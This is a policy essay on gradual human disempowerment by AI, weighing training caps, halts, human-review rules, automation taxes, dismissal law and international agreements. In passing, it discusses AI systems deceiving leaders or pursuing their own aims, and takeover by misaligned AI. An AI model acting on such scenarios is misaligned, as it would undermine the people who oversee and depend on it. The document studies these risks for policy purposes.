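| 50% | 2.4 | Over 99% |
| 82% | 6.8 | 84% |
| 87% | 4.4 | 43% |
| 90% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 1.0 | 9% |

Labour's share in the first row is far higher than in any real economy, so the table is not a forecast of when wages would fall. But the timing of a cap matters a great deal in a model like this. A cap at 82% would hold wages at their peak, while a cap at 90% would hold them at less than a quarter of that level. Nobody knows whether today's AI would put a real economy before or after the peak.

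Even a late cap would help workers in this model if people kept building machines. If the number of machines doubled while AI stayed at 90% of tasks, the remaining human work would become scarce again and the wage would rise from 1.6 to about 12. Korinek and Suh simulate a similar case, in which AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of tasks that are harder to automate. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows limits on chip production, which could slow such a recovery.

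Merely slowing AI down is less reliable. In another simulation, machines take over only 1% of the remaining tasks each year, but production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals. Wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce. If better algorithms gradually eroded a cap, the result might be the same.

The best reply to all this is that a government may stop depending on its citizens well before employers stop depending on workers. Nurses, cooks and builders might still do work that machines can't do, and earn good money, while AI reads intercepted messages, identifies protesters and processes tax returns. The government would still want the nurses' taxes, and a nurses' strike would still hurt, but the state would employ fewer people who could refuse an order.

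Labour's share of income could also be high while many people are powerless. When Korinek and Suh allow workers to differ in skill, they find that a shrinking group of superstars may earn more and more while automation devalues most of the workforce. If 5% of people did all the work AI couldn't do, labour would still be scarce, but the other 95% would have no valuable labour to withhold.

Complementarity is therefore a good reason to expect that an early cap would prevent mass poverty, but a weaker reason to expect that people would keep their influence over the state. It hardly applies to culture, where people can rely on a chatbot's judgement instead of their own without anybody losing a job.

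### Would owners and voters keep control?

A machine can take a worker's job without owning anything. If AI does the work, the money that used to go to wages goes to shareholders as profit, and shareholders are people. Critics of the disempowerment hypothesis point out that competition doesn't force an owner to give her AI any property. She can let it run the business unsupervised and still keep the earnings herself. If AI systems did earn money of their own, voters could tax it heavily. People with money would also still choose which films, news and companions to pay for, which would limit how far culture could drift even if machines produced all of it.

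The critics make a similar point about the fairly small number of people who run the leading AI companies and the strongest governments. These people deal with one another repeatedly, so they have a chance to cooperate, and they would have strong reason to act if they saw that they were all losing control. The critics find it hard to imagine them giving up power unless their AI systems deceived them or pursued other aims. So they expect gradual disempowerment to end either in a takeover by misaligned AI or in a few people holding nearly all the power.

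A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a forum discussion of the original paper, argued that corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets people correct it, would solve gradual disempowerment. A cap fits this argument well. If it prevents anyone from building a superintelligence with its own aims, the remaining systems are ones that people own and can switch off.

The reply is that competition can constrain owners too. If an executive loses business because she insists on studying every contract herself, her shareholders may replace her. Heads of companies and governments already spend much of their time doing what their institutions require. Suppose half of all capital belongs to owners who insist on understanding major decisions, and it grows by 3% a year. The other half belongs to owners who let AI decide everything, and it grows by 5%. After 30 years the careful owners have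 36% of the total, and after a century 13%. An agreement to slow down wouldn't help much if only half the owners joined, because the other half would grow faster and end up with most of the capital.

But the owners who let AI decide are still owners. Whether they have lost influence depends on whether they could change course if they wanted to, and how much they would lose by doing so. The critics also answer that rivalry usually moves power from one person to another, which is wasteful but doesn't give it to machines. This seems right under a cap, because systems that still need people to supervise them and do the harder work are unlikely to leave every owner and president powerless.

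This is much less reassuring for people who don't own companies. Imagine a country of 100 people in which ten own all the companies. If wages disappear, people as a group still receive all the income, but the other ninety have lost their share. The critics mostly accept that this could happen, and some consider it a serious danger. Obedient AI would not prevent it, because obedient systems serve whoever is entitled to give them orders.

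Some of the critics' optimism also depends on AI that a cap would forbid. They imagine leaders with honest, superhuman advisers who warn them of trouble years in advance and help them reach agreements. Under a cap, leaders' advisers would be only about as good as they are now. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers gradual disempowerment a major problem even if humanity survives the faster dangers, and he knows of no good solution.

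### Time to adapt and time to spread

A halt would also give institutions time to adapt, and gradual change leaves more room for correction than a sudden takeover. Courts could settle who is liable when an AI system makes a mistake. Schools could find out which skills pupils lose when they rely on AI, and governments could try different ways of taxing profits before they had to depend on the revenue. Korinek and Suh conclude in the revised version of their paper that there is always enough work for people if automation is slow enough.

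Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would remove that risk, each year of delay adds 0.1 percentage points of risk. People also die during a delay, about 0.75% of the population each year, and better medicine might have saved some of them. Whichever of these harms is counted, he concludes that a delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks this is quite achievable, at least for the first few years, when researchers can work on the easiest unsolved problems.

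His calculation leaves out gradual disempowerment, but one could add it. Suppose a halt lowers the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point a year, while unregulated delegation raises the risk of a lasting loss of influence by 0.3 points a year. The halt is still clearly worth having, since humanity comes out 0.6 points ahead each year after subtracting both the delegation risk and the background risk. After ten years, though, delegation has added three points of risk that the halt did nothing to prevent. If progress on safety slows over that decade while delegation continues, each further year of the halt is worth less than the one before. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a halt could be well worth having and still not be enough by itself.

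Delegation also becomes harder to reverse as it spreads. If a hospital lets AI read its scans, it can go back to radiologists fairly easily after a year, because it still employs them. After fifteen years, many of them have retired, few students have chosen the specialty, and the hospital has spent the savings on other things. Going back would mean years of training and longer waits for patients, which health ministers would not want to defend.

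People may also feel little need to adapt. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages are highest just before they fall. A cap near that point might give workers decades of good pay, which would leave them little reason to campaign for limits on what AI is allowed to decide.

Waiting helps with problems that people solve through experience, such as how to spot a fake video or whom to sue. It makes things worse where the alternative to AI is declining, as with the hospital's radiologists. A government could fund training during a halt to preserve some of those alternatives, but a treaty that only limits capability gives it no particular reason to do so.

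### Krueger's case for stopping AI

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with five others and now argues for stopping the development of more powerful AI everywhere, indefinitely. In Krueger (2026), *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, he names gradual disempowerment as one of two routes to human extinction, alongside a sudden event with rogue AI. He calls an international ban the main action people must take, and thinks other measures may reduce the risk but not to an acceptable level.

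Part of Krueger's reasoning is that the worst forms of gradual disempowerment would require much better AI than exists today. He told a committee of Canada's parliament that even if companies kept control of superintelligent AI, he would expect it to replace people throughout society. Almost everyone would be unemployed, and political power would pass to systems that make decisions too quickly for people to participate meaningfully. A ban that stopped superintelligence from being built would prevent this outcome.

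Yet he thinks the process could begin before superintelligence. In *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* (2026), he describes how companies and governments standardise their work and manage more and more of life through measurements that miss much of what matters. This can happen "even with stupid AI", and one could argue that advertising, corporate media and money in politics have already started it. Smarter AI might use better judgement, he adds, but that would also tempt people to put it in charge of more. He sees no natural limit to how many decisions people will hand over to systems that are good enough, even ones they don't trust.

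On those premises, a training cap can't be a complete answer. Krueger's reasons for wanting to stop AI anyway have more to do with enforcement. He argues in *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* (2026) that, apart from domestic politics, rivalry between the United States and China is the main obstacle to serious regulation. Under an agreement that let some AI development continue, the two countries would have to decide together which computations were safe, although no existing test can establish that a system won't go rogue. Each would also have to trust the other not to misuse the chips it was allowed to keep. A country that broke the agreement might need only days to adapt an existing model. If nobody had advanced chips or the factories to make them, a violator would need years to rebuild, giving the others time to negotiate.

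His stop would therefore go further than a training cap. He told the Canadian committee that one simple way to do this would be to eliminate advanced AI chips and the factories that produce them, although there might be less costly ways. He doubts that the common idea of approving a list of existing models and banning further training goes far enough, since better tools can make an old model much more powerful. Governments could try to restrict what people ask the models to do, but users could probably break a forbidden job into permitted pieces.

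This objection concerns old models that help to build more dangerous AI. Krueger doesn't say in that essay what should happen to the systems already used in banks and ministries, but removing the chips would affect them too, because large models would become scarce and expensive to run. Korinek and Suh's example gives a rough idea of the trade-off between work and income, if chips stand for machines in general. Suppose machines can do 90% of tasks and half of the machines disappear. People then do about 17% of the tasks instead of 10%, but output falls by nearly half and wages fall by more than a third.

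In a discussion under a copy of the essay, Krueger suggests testing any policy by imagining that you can choose it by magic but can't control how people behave afterwards. Under this test, a limit on how people use AI has to deal with their incentives to ignore it. A training cap alone would not change the bank's reasons for replacing its loan officers, whereas scarce chips would at least make replacing them more expensive.

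Krueger thinks stopping AI would free countries to regulate according to their own values, with less fear of losing competitiveness, and he doesn't present it as an alternative to other regulation. David Manheim largely agrees, but argues in *Treaties, regulations, and research can be complements* that treaties and regulation address different classes of problems and shouldn't be treated as rivals. That seems right for gradual disempowerment, and it is compatible with nearly everything Krueger says. Governments would still have to pass rules about delegation, though a stop could make that easier.

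He also expects many people to want a stop for reasons close to the disempowerment argument. In *On the political feasibility of stopping AI* (2026), he writes that society needs more time to prepare for a general-purpose replacement for people, and that many people won't like the idea of becoming obsolete. That dislike could fade as people get used to AI, which is another reason a delay may not favour human control.

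### Who would control the halt?

Restraining AI development could itself take influence away from most people. Carlsmith supports serious efforts to slow AI down, but his biggest worry about them is that they may concentrate power.

He thinks the problem is manageable within a country. A regulator can decide which AI projects go ahead without building any AI itself, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making them. Rival states have no neutral body to do this. If an international agency had to judge whether a new American system was safe, its staff would need to see how the system worked, and the US government would assume that some of them would pass the details to China. Rival states could get around this with a single project that shares everything, or one country could become strong enough to impose its rules on the rest. Either would leave a small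 group in control of the most powerful technology in the world.

A treaty that stopped development and never approved new systems would avoid much of this difficulty because countries would have fewer secrets to share. It would still need inspectors, whose job would get harder as algorithms improved. Carlsmith calculates that at the recent pace of improvement, a hidden project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Inspectors would eventually have to look for research that needs hardly any equipment, and he finds the surveillance this would require much more frightening than monitoring chips. Governments might also use AI to do the monitoring, and would then be relying on AI to enforce a treaty meant to control it.

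He suggests some safeguards, such as dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring them to be open about their work, and setting an end date for their powers. An end date is a poor fit for a halt that may need to last for decades. He also points out that uncontrolled AI development could concentrate power in companies or governments, and that a halt might give countries time to strengthen their checks and balances. He doesn't claim to know which effect would be larger.

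Krueger's proposal is partly a response to the same fear. He expects people to distrust any plan that gives governments or other bodies control over very powerful AI, and thinks they would find a plain ban easier to understand and trust. A world without advanced chips would need fewer officials to decide who may use them for what. But somebody would still have to find hidden chips, and a state with the authority to search for them everywhere could use that authority for other purposes.

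### What evidence would favour each side?

Researchers could start by looking at wages in occupations that already use a lot of AI. If the remaining loan officers earn more as their banks use more AI, people and AI are probably complements there, and a cap would protect them. If their pay falls while the bank still needs them, that part of the economy may already be past the peak in Korinek and Suh's model. Researchers would also need to check how many people share in any gains, since a few specialists could be paid well while everyone else loses influence.

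The most useful evidence on the political reply would come from governments that automate their tax offices or police earlier than similar governments do. If the early adopters still give way to strikes and protests as often as before, citizens have kept more leverage than Kulveit and colleagues fear. If they start to ignore protests while employment remains high, a cap that preserves jobs won't be enough.

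It would also help to know what happens when owners overrule their AI systems. A board that can reject its system's advice without losing much money is still in charge. But if boards that do so tend to lose customers or get replaced, owners have little real control, even when the systems obey every order.

Organisations that keep the same model for several years could show, on a small scale, what a cap would do. If they stop delegating new kinds of decisions to it after a year or two, a cap would probably keep delegation from growing. If they delegate more every year, a cap would leave much of the problem unsolved. They could also switch the model off for a week from time to time to see whether staff can still do the work. If staff still can after five years, the organisation still has a choice about how much to delegate.

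## Which rules on the use of AI could slow delegation?

A halt would still let banks and ministries delegate any work that existing AI can do, so any further restraint would have to come from rules on use, meaning laws about what AI systems may decide, own or replace rather than how developers train them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several such rules but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. Each rule requires giving up something valuable, and the more a company has to give up, the more it gains by getting around the rule.

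### Would a human reviewer help?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand the output, override it and stop the system. High-risk uses include assessing credit, choosing job applicants and some police work. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, gives late technical standards and unprepared national authorities as reasons. It also relaxed companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough to work with it. Companies now only have to take measures to support this.

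Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, if the law allows it or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

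The European Commission has proposed rewriting the article as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. A bank could then automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the campaign group EDRi welcomed signs that member states would reject the new structure. A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) restored the wording of a right. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments agreed on a negotiating position in October, but that the European Parliament still had to settle its own. The current article remains in force until the governments and Parliament pass a new law.

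A right to request human review protects far fewer jobs than a requirement that people review every decision. Suppose a bank gets 100,000 loan applications a year and refuses 30,000, and one in twenty of the refused applicants requests a review. At half an hour each, those 1,500 reviews take 750 hours, less than half of one employee's working year. If the law required a half-hour review of every application, the bank would need about 30 people.

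The bank could respond by giving its reviewers two minutes per file. Courts can sometimes detect such token review. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's human checks before it dismissed drivers for suspected fraud were little more than symbolic. That year the EU's Court of Justice also ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. But a court reviews one case, long after the decision, and a reviewer who agrees with the model 99% of the time may be careless or may be working with a very good model.

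Even careful reviewers don't always improve the result. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) cites an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists received high-quality AI predictions but became no more accurate, because they weighed the predictions incorrectly. According to *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people often rely too much on AI because nobody rewards them for the effort of thinking. In its experiment, bonuses that varied with the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI. But participants completed fewer tasks, and such bonuses could lead people to distrust the AI even when it was clearly better.

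### Why better AI makes reviewers more expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that motivating people to oversee AI becomes harder and more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable, which Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* calls a "contracting paradox". *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a more general version, in which the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit if they are paid only according to the accuracy of the final result.

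Suppose a proper check of a loan file takes effort that the reviewer values at $2, and catches 80% of the model's mistakes. The bank can't see how hard she looks, so it pays her a bonus whenever the final decision is right.

| | Model wrong in 1 file in 10 | Model wrong in 1 file in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| How much checking raises her chance of a bonus | 8 percentage points | 0.08 percentage points |
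| Bonus per file that makes checking worthwhile for her | $25 | $2,500 |
| Average saving to the bank, if a mistake costs $10,000 | $800 | $8 |

With the better model, a check is still worth four times the effort it takes. But the bank would have to pay $2,500 on almost every file to save $8, so it would sensibly stop trying. If the law still required a reviewer, the bank would employ one who had little reason to read the files.

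The bank could instead plant a wrong recommendation in one file in twenty and pay the reviewer $50 for each one she finds. A proper check would then earn her $2 on average, however good the model was. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-ray scans of luggage. A regulator could require such tests and publish the results, and it would learn much more from them than from a record of signatures.

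Reviewers also need to keep the skill to disagree. In the model in *The Institutional Window* (2026), people learn from cases in which the AI fails and lose skill on cases they leave to it. If the AI fails in a share π of cases, people learn at a rate φ and they forget at a rate γ, they keep their skill only by working on at least this share of cases themselves:

γ / (φπ + γ)

If people learn ten times as fast as they forget, the formula gives a share of 50% when the AI fails in one case in ten, and 91% when it fails in one in a hundred. For radiologists, the paper puts the share at more than nine scans in ten, so a hospital that followed this advice would get little benefit from its AI.

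The result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking a correct answer. In the paper's other version, where they learn something, the required share still rises as the AI improves. But if people learn half as much from a correct answer as from a mistake, the two figures fall to 15% and 17%, which a hospital could manage. A rule that reserved one scan in six for radiologists working without AI might therefore preserve more human judgement than a rule that required them to sign off on every scan.

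### A tax on automated jobs

A review rule keeps a person involved in a decision, and a tax on automation makes it less profitable to replace that person. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compared six policies in their model of layoffs and found that only a tax on each automated job fully corrects the excess automation.

Suppose automating one more job would add $4,000 to a firm's profit. A 30% tax on profits leaves $2,800, so the firm still goes ahead. A basic income doesn't change the decision either, because it adds the same amount to the firm's sales whether or not the firm automates. A $36,000 tax on automating the job turns the gain into a $32,000 loss, so the firm keeps the worker. Giving workers a stake in the company has only a small effect. In the earlier market of ten firms, each would automate 53 jobs instead of 56 even if workers received all the profits.

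The tax rate doesn't have to be exact. In the model, the profits that firms lose through excess automation rise with the square of the excess. A tax of $18,000, half the correct rate, would halve the excess and so remove three quarters of the loss. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, and if displaced workers found good jobs, the correct rate would fall.

It would be much harder to decide what counts as an automated job. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think a tax authority could use payroll records, compulsory reports and audits of what companies buy. That might work for a bank that dismisses 50 loan officers and buys lending software in the same month. But a new online lender that never employed loan officers has no earlier payroll to compare. Another bank might keep ten officers who each handle five times as many files, or pay an outside company for finished credit decisions.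 If officials count only dismissals, firms will leave posts empty when people resign. Officials could tax computing power instead, which is easier to measure, but a doctor who asked AI for a second opinion would then pay as much as a clinic that used the same amount of computing power to replace her.

The tax also has the wrong target for preventing gradual disempowerment, because it is designed to bring about the firms' joint optimum, which can itself be to replace all workers. A government that wanted to keep people in work to preserve their influence would have to set its own target. In the earlier example of full automation, where AI cost $10,000 per job, keeping half of the jobs human would take a tax of $61,000 per automated job, about six times the cost of the AI. A tax that large would give firms a strong incentive to avoid it by describing their software as something the tax doesn't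 cover.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue progressively and using some of the money to subsidise human participation in important sectors. A subsidy for each human loan officer would affect the bank's choice much as the tax does. Officials could administer it by counting loan officers, but they would still have to find out whether those officers decided anything.

### Property, office and legal personality

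Kulveit and colleagues also propose limits on AI systems owning assets or taking part in markets. Laws passed in Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 deny AI legal personhood, so an AI system there can't own a house or sue anyone in its own name. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every company director to be a natural person. The rules on public office are less settled. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement, although he kept legal responsibility for it.

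These rules do little to slow delegation, because the bank doesn't need its lending model to own anything. The bank owns the model, keeps the profits and is responsible for its mistakes. A human director can approve whatever the AI recommends and still meet a requirement that directors be natural persons. An owner could also write into a company's statutes that its managers must follow an AI system's instructions, which would give the system practical control of the company's property without legal personality.

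The rules are still worth having because they cost companies little. Hardly any company would earn more today if its software could own land, so few have a reason to fight a ban. If AI systems could hold property, they could build up wealth over decades and bid against people for land and energy, as in the worst version of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario. A ban also means there is a person whom a court can order to change course. Introducing a ban would be much harder once AI systems owned a large part of the economy and could pay for lobbyists.

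### Can the law stop a company from dismissing people?

Chinese courts have partly done this. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes the case of Zhou, a quality supervisor who earned 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month checking the output of AI models. When AI models took over his work, his company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan. He refused, and the company dismissed him.

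Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a "major change" in objective circumstances, such as a merger or relocation, if the change makes the contract impossible to carry out. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ruled that replacing Zhou with AI didn't count as such a change. It also found that a 40% pay cut wasn't a reasonable offer. An arbitration panel in Beijing had reached a similar result for a worker who collected map data, in a case published in December 2025. The panel reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive and couldn't pass the risk of that choice to its employee.

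The Beijing argument would apply however good AI became, since adopting it would still be the company's choice. In eWeek's *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings*, Judge Shi Guoqiang said AI could not yet "substantially replace human workers". His remark offers less lasting protection because a later court might disagree, but a halt would make it easier for courts to keep taking his view.

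Neither decision forbids a company to automate. Zhou's company had to pay him more than 260,000 yuan, a little over ten months of his old salary, and a company that could do without him would save that much within a year. Severance pay does weaken the incentive to replace workers. In the layoff model, a payment of $20,000 per displaced worker would reduce automation from 56 jobs per firm to 37. But the model has only one period, while a real firm pays severance once and saves the wage every year, so the actual effect would be smaller.

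The Chinese government has since gone further, though mostly through recommendations. In guidelines published in October 2026, the State Council wants officials to manage the "scope, pace, and intensity" of AI in labour-intensive industries, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). The council also encourages companies to warn employees before a large deployment and help them find new roles. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) adds that the guidelines provide for a mechanism to assess the risks to jobs. If officials could delay a deployment after a bad assessment, the mechanism would be one of the few measures anywhere that govern the speed of delegation. But the government also wants AI agents and smart devices almost everywhere by 2030, and officials with adoption targets to meet may not look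 carefully for risks.

The EU's directive on platform work covers drivers, couriers and others who get their jobs through an app. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Under the directive, a person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. This limits what software may decide about workers, but a platform could still replace its drivers with self-driving cars.

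Dismissal rules also protect current employees better than they protect jobs. The companies in Anthropic's interviews mostly cut hiring, so a ban on dismissals would barely have affected them. Such a ban might make things worse for young people, because an employer who knows she can't replace a new recruit with AI later may prefer to use AI from the start. Some employers also make AI copies of employees before replacing them. Chinese media reported that a company in Shandong used an AI replica of a former employee to continue his tasks.

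### Strengthening people instead of restricting AI

Other measures try to make people more effective rather than restrict AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates, systems that argue for one person's interests and can keep up with the systems on the other side. Few people now have the time to contest even one decision by a bank. If a bank refused a woman's loan application, her delegate could read the decision, find that the bank had counted one debt twice, and file an objection the same evening. Delegates for a thousand borrowers could compare their refusals and show that the bank treats one district worse than another.

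Perhaps only the bank loses much when a borrower gets a better AI advocate, so the incentive to evade the rule is weaker than with a tax. A halt could also help, because it might prevent banks from moving to much stronger models than their customers can use. But the borrower is still delegating to an AI, and if she can't judge whether it represents her well, she depends on the company that made it, which may also be selling software to the bank.

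Kulveit and colleagues also want faster, more representative and more robust democratic procedures. In an afternoon, a ministry can change the software that awards housing benefit, while parliament may need two years to change the law behind it. Parliament could narrow that gap by reserving the right to suspend a system until members have voted. Kulveit and colleagues would also invest in tools such as conditional prediction markets. Traders in these markets might bet on what unemployment would be if a law passed and if it failed, and the difference in prices gives an estimate of the law's effect.

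However, faster and more direct democracy also leaves the state more exposed to AI's influence on public opinion. A quick vote is most useful for stopping something, such as a benefit system that makes obvious mistakes, and is poorly suited to writing a tax code.

They would also require AI systems or their output to be understandable to people in areas such as law and science. This would slow delegation more than any other rule in this group, since a ministry couldn't adopt a 9,000-page regulation that only another AI system could follow. But people would lose the benefits of useful AI work they couldn't understand, and the ministry might satisfy the rule with a readable summary that left out the difficult parts.

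### Which rules reach the state and culture?

Most of these measures concern the economy, where there are jobs to count and contracts to inspect.

| Measure | Economy | State | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Lending, hiring and other high-risk uses | Benefits and policing, but not the armed forces | Hardly at all |
| Tax on automated jobs | Paid work in companies | Hardly at all, since a ministry would be paying its own government | Hardly at all, since an AI companion usually replaces no employee |
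| Limits on ownership and office | Property and company boards | Ministers and other officials | No |
| Dismissal rules | Current employees | Current officials | No |
| AI delegates and faster democracy | Borrowers, workers and customers | Voters and people who deal with officials | Possibly, but people might rely on AI even more |

The gap in the state column is serious. The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it leaves out the soldiers whose power to refuse an order matters most. A government can also exempt itself from a rule more easily than a bank can. Rules for the security services would probably have to be written into a constitution or overseen by a court that the government couldn't easily replace.

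Culture is even harder to regulate. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or depict child sexual abuse, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains. That ban covers particular kinds of content, but no comparable rule could require a lonely man to ask his brother for advice instead of a chatbot, and few people would want one. For culture, Kulveit and colleagues rely on social norms, such as disapproval of AI that is too autonomous or that nobody can hold to account. Norms can be powerful, but they also change as people use AI, and some people who have close relationships with AI are already trying to reduce the stigma around such relationships.

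### How long could the rules hold?

The layoff model gives a rough idea of how much more a firm gains by breaking a rule as AI gets cheaper. Suppose the law allows each of the ten firms to automate only 20 of its 100 jobs. If AI costs $40,000 per job, a firm that secretly automates as many as it likes gains $648,000. If AI costs $10,000, the same firm gains about $2.2 million. As AI gets cheaper, it also gets better, which makes the inspectors' job harder because the firm needs fewer people who might report it. Competition from foreign firms that face no such limit adds to the pressure on governments to relax it.

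A training cap would slow this down by limiting what AI can do. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that stopgaps may be important steps towards better solutions, and if a halt made a rule last fifteen years instead of five, people would have more time to find those solutions. But governments would need to act early, because a law that reserves some loan decisions for people is easy to follow while banks still employ loan officers and very expensive once those officers have all retired.

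## Would such rules need international agreement, and could one hold?

A government that requires its banks to leave loan decisions to people may worry that the banks, and eventually the whole country, will fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues think this worry is justified, because countries that give up some of AI's economic gains may be overtaken by those whose people are most disempowered. If they are right, national rules on AI use would last only until the competition became too strong, and governments would have to agree on such rules with each other.

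### Does a cautious country get overtaken?

A firm that falls far enough behind goes bankrupt, but a country usually just becomes relatively poorer. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. The cautious one grows by 2% a year, and the other, which delegates everything it can to AI, grows by 4%. After 30 years the cautious country is 81% richer than it was, although its economy is only 56% as large as its rival's. Its people might accept that gap in order to stay in charge.

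Slower growth is harder to accept if the two countries are military rivals. If the faster country spends 2% of its income on its armed forces, the cautious one has to spend 3.6% of its own to match it after 30 years, and 6.4% after 60. Countries have sustained military spending at those levels, but here the share would keep rising. A country with friendly neighbours or a strong ally could accept this for much longer than one that expects an invasion.

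A halt would help the cautious country by limiting how far it could fall behind. Suppose existing AI could eventually raise output by 20%, and the cautious country accepts only half of that gain while an otherwise equal rival takes all of it. The cautious country's economy would end up about 8% smaller than its rival's and stay there. Without a halt, each new generation of AI could widen the gap.

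Trade also matters, but only for some kinds of work. In the earlier example, it took about 30 people to review 100,000 loan applications for half an hour each. If each reviewer costs the bank $100,000 a year, the rule adds $30 per application. Every bank that lends in the country, including foreign ones, would have to pay this, so none would lose customers to a rival that skipped the review. Borrowers would probably bear most of the cost. But a company that processes insurance claims for clients abroad could lose its contracts to a competitor in a country without the rule.

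National law can therefore achieve a lot in hospitals, schools, courts, benefit offices and most lending, but it is much weaker in software, translation and manufacturing. This boundary can shift, because AI may make it easier to buy a diagnosis or legal advice from abroad, and investors can move their money to countries where banks earn more. Even so, the claim that cautious countries get overtaken applies much more to armies and exporters than to most of the places where people make decisions about one another.

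### Do countries undercut one another?

Corporate tax is the best-known case of governments competing by lowering a standard. Competition clearly lowered the average official rate in the countries the OECD tracks, from about 28% in 2000 to about 21% in the early 2020s, but the rate then levelled off well above zero. Companies' share of total tax revenue rose slightly over the same period, partly because profits grew and governments removed exemptions.

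The evidence on labour standards is mixed. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati studied 135 countries between 1985 and 2002 and found that when other countries weakened their labour standards, a country tended to weaken its own. The effect was clearer in enforcement than in the wording of laws. Brian Greenhill, Layna Mosley and Aseem Prakash studied 90 developing countries over almost the same years and found that those that exported to countries with strong labour laws tended to adopt stronger laws. Both findings can be true, because a government can pass a good law to please the countries that buy its exports and then employ too few inspectors to enforce it. Rules about human oversight would be especially easy to pass and then leave unenforced.

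Strict rules can also spread from a large market. Companies that want to sell in the EU follow its rules, and often find it cheaper to follow them everywhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. But she argues that this works only if a company can't easily separate its European business from the rest. A manufacturer may prefer to make one kind of plug for all its markets, but a bank can quite easily employ human reviewers in Paris and none in Dubai, so an EU rule requiring human reviewers might not spread this way.

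Rules can lose important protections as they spread from one country to another. Brazil's data protection law resembles the EU's and gives people a right to have automated decisions reviewed. Congress wanted to require that a person do the review, but in 2019 the president vetoed that requirement, arguing that it would make many start-ups' business models unworkable and affect how lenders assess credit risk.

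Competitiveness has also been a reason for loosening older rules. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025 lets companies automate important decisions in most cases without first meeting one of the narrow conditions in EU law. People can still ask for human intervention, and stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers said the Act as a whole would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years. The European Commission included a rewrite of the EU's rules on automated decisions in a package meant to make European companies more competitive, but member states resisted the change.

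Competitive pressure seems limited in both cases. Britain has to keep its data protection close enough to the EU's for personal data to keep flowing freely between them. Much of what these rules cover, such as a landlord's choice of tenant, faces little foreign competition. A government may cite competitiveness because it is a popular argument, even where national law could bind every rival.

### The minimum tax and its American exemption

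In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of companies with annual revenue above €750 million. The agreement is relevant to AI because it gives countries almost no reason to undercut one another. Suppose such a company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. That country collects €5 million, and the country where the parent company is based can collect the other €10 million needed to reach 15%. If it doesn't, other countries where the group operates can. The low-tax country can't attract the company by giving up the €10 million, so it might as well collect it.

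Some low-tax countries have done this. Ireland expects €5 billion from the tax next year and €3 billion a year over the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls, despite earlier fears that companies would leave. Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, asks whether governments will now compete through tax incentives instead. That would be unsurprising, since a rule against one kind of undercutting often makes other kinds more attractive.

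The agreement survived, but the United States, its most powerful member, got different terms by threatening the others. It never adopted the tax at home, and in 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on countries that applied the new charges to American companies. The other G7 governments then offered an exemption, which the wider group of countries accepted in January 2026. Foreign governments no longer collect the missing tax on an American group's profits in third countries or in the United States. American companies still pay the top-up taxes that countries such as Ireland charge on profits earned there.

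A similar agreement on automation would face the same threat, probably from the United States again, because many of the companies that sell AI are based there. It would also have to address the movement of income between countries. If a call centre in Kenya closes because its clients buy AI from California, Kenya loses the wages and has little profit to tax. The 2021 deal included a separate plan to tax the largest companies partly where their customers are, but that plan never took effect. Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that governments have asked the OECD to plan further work.

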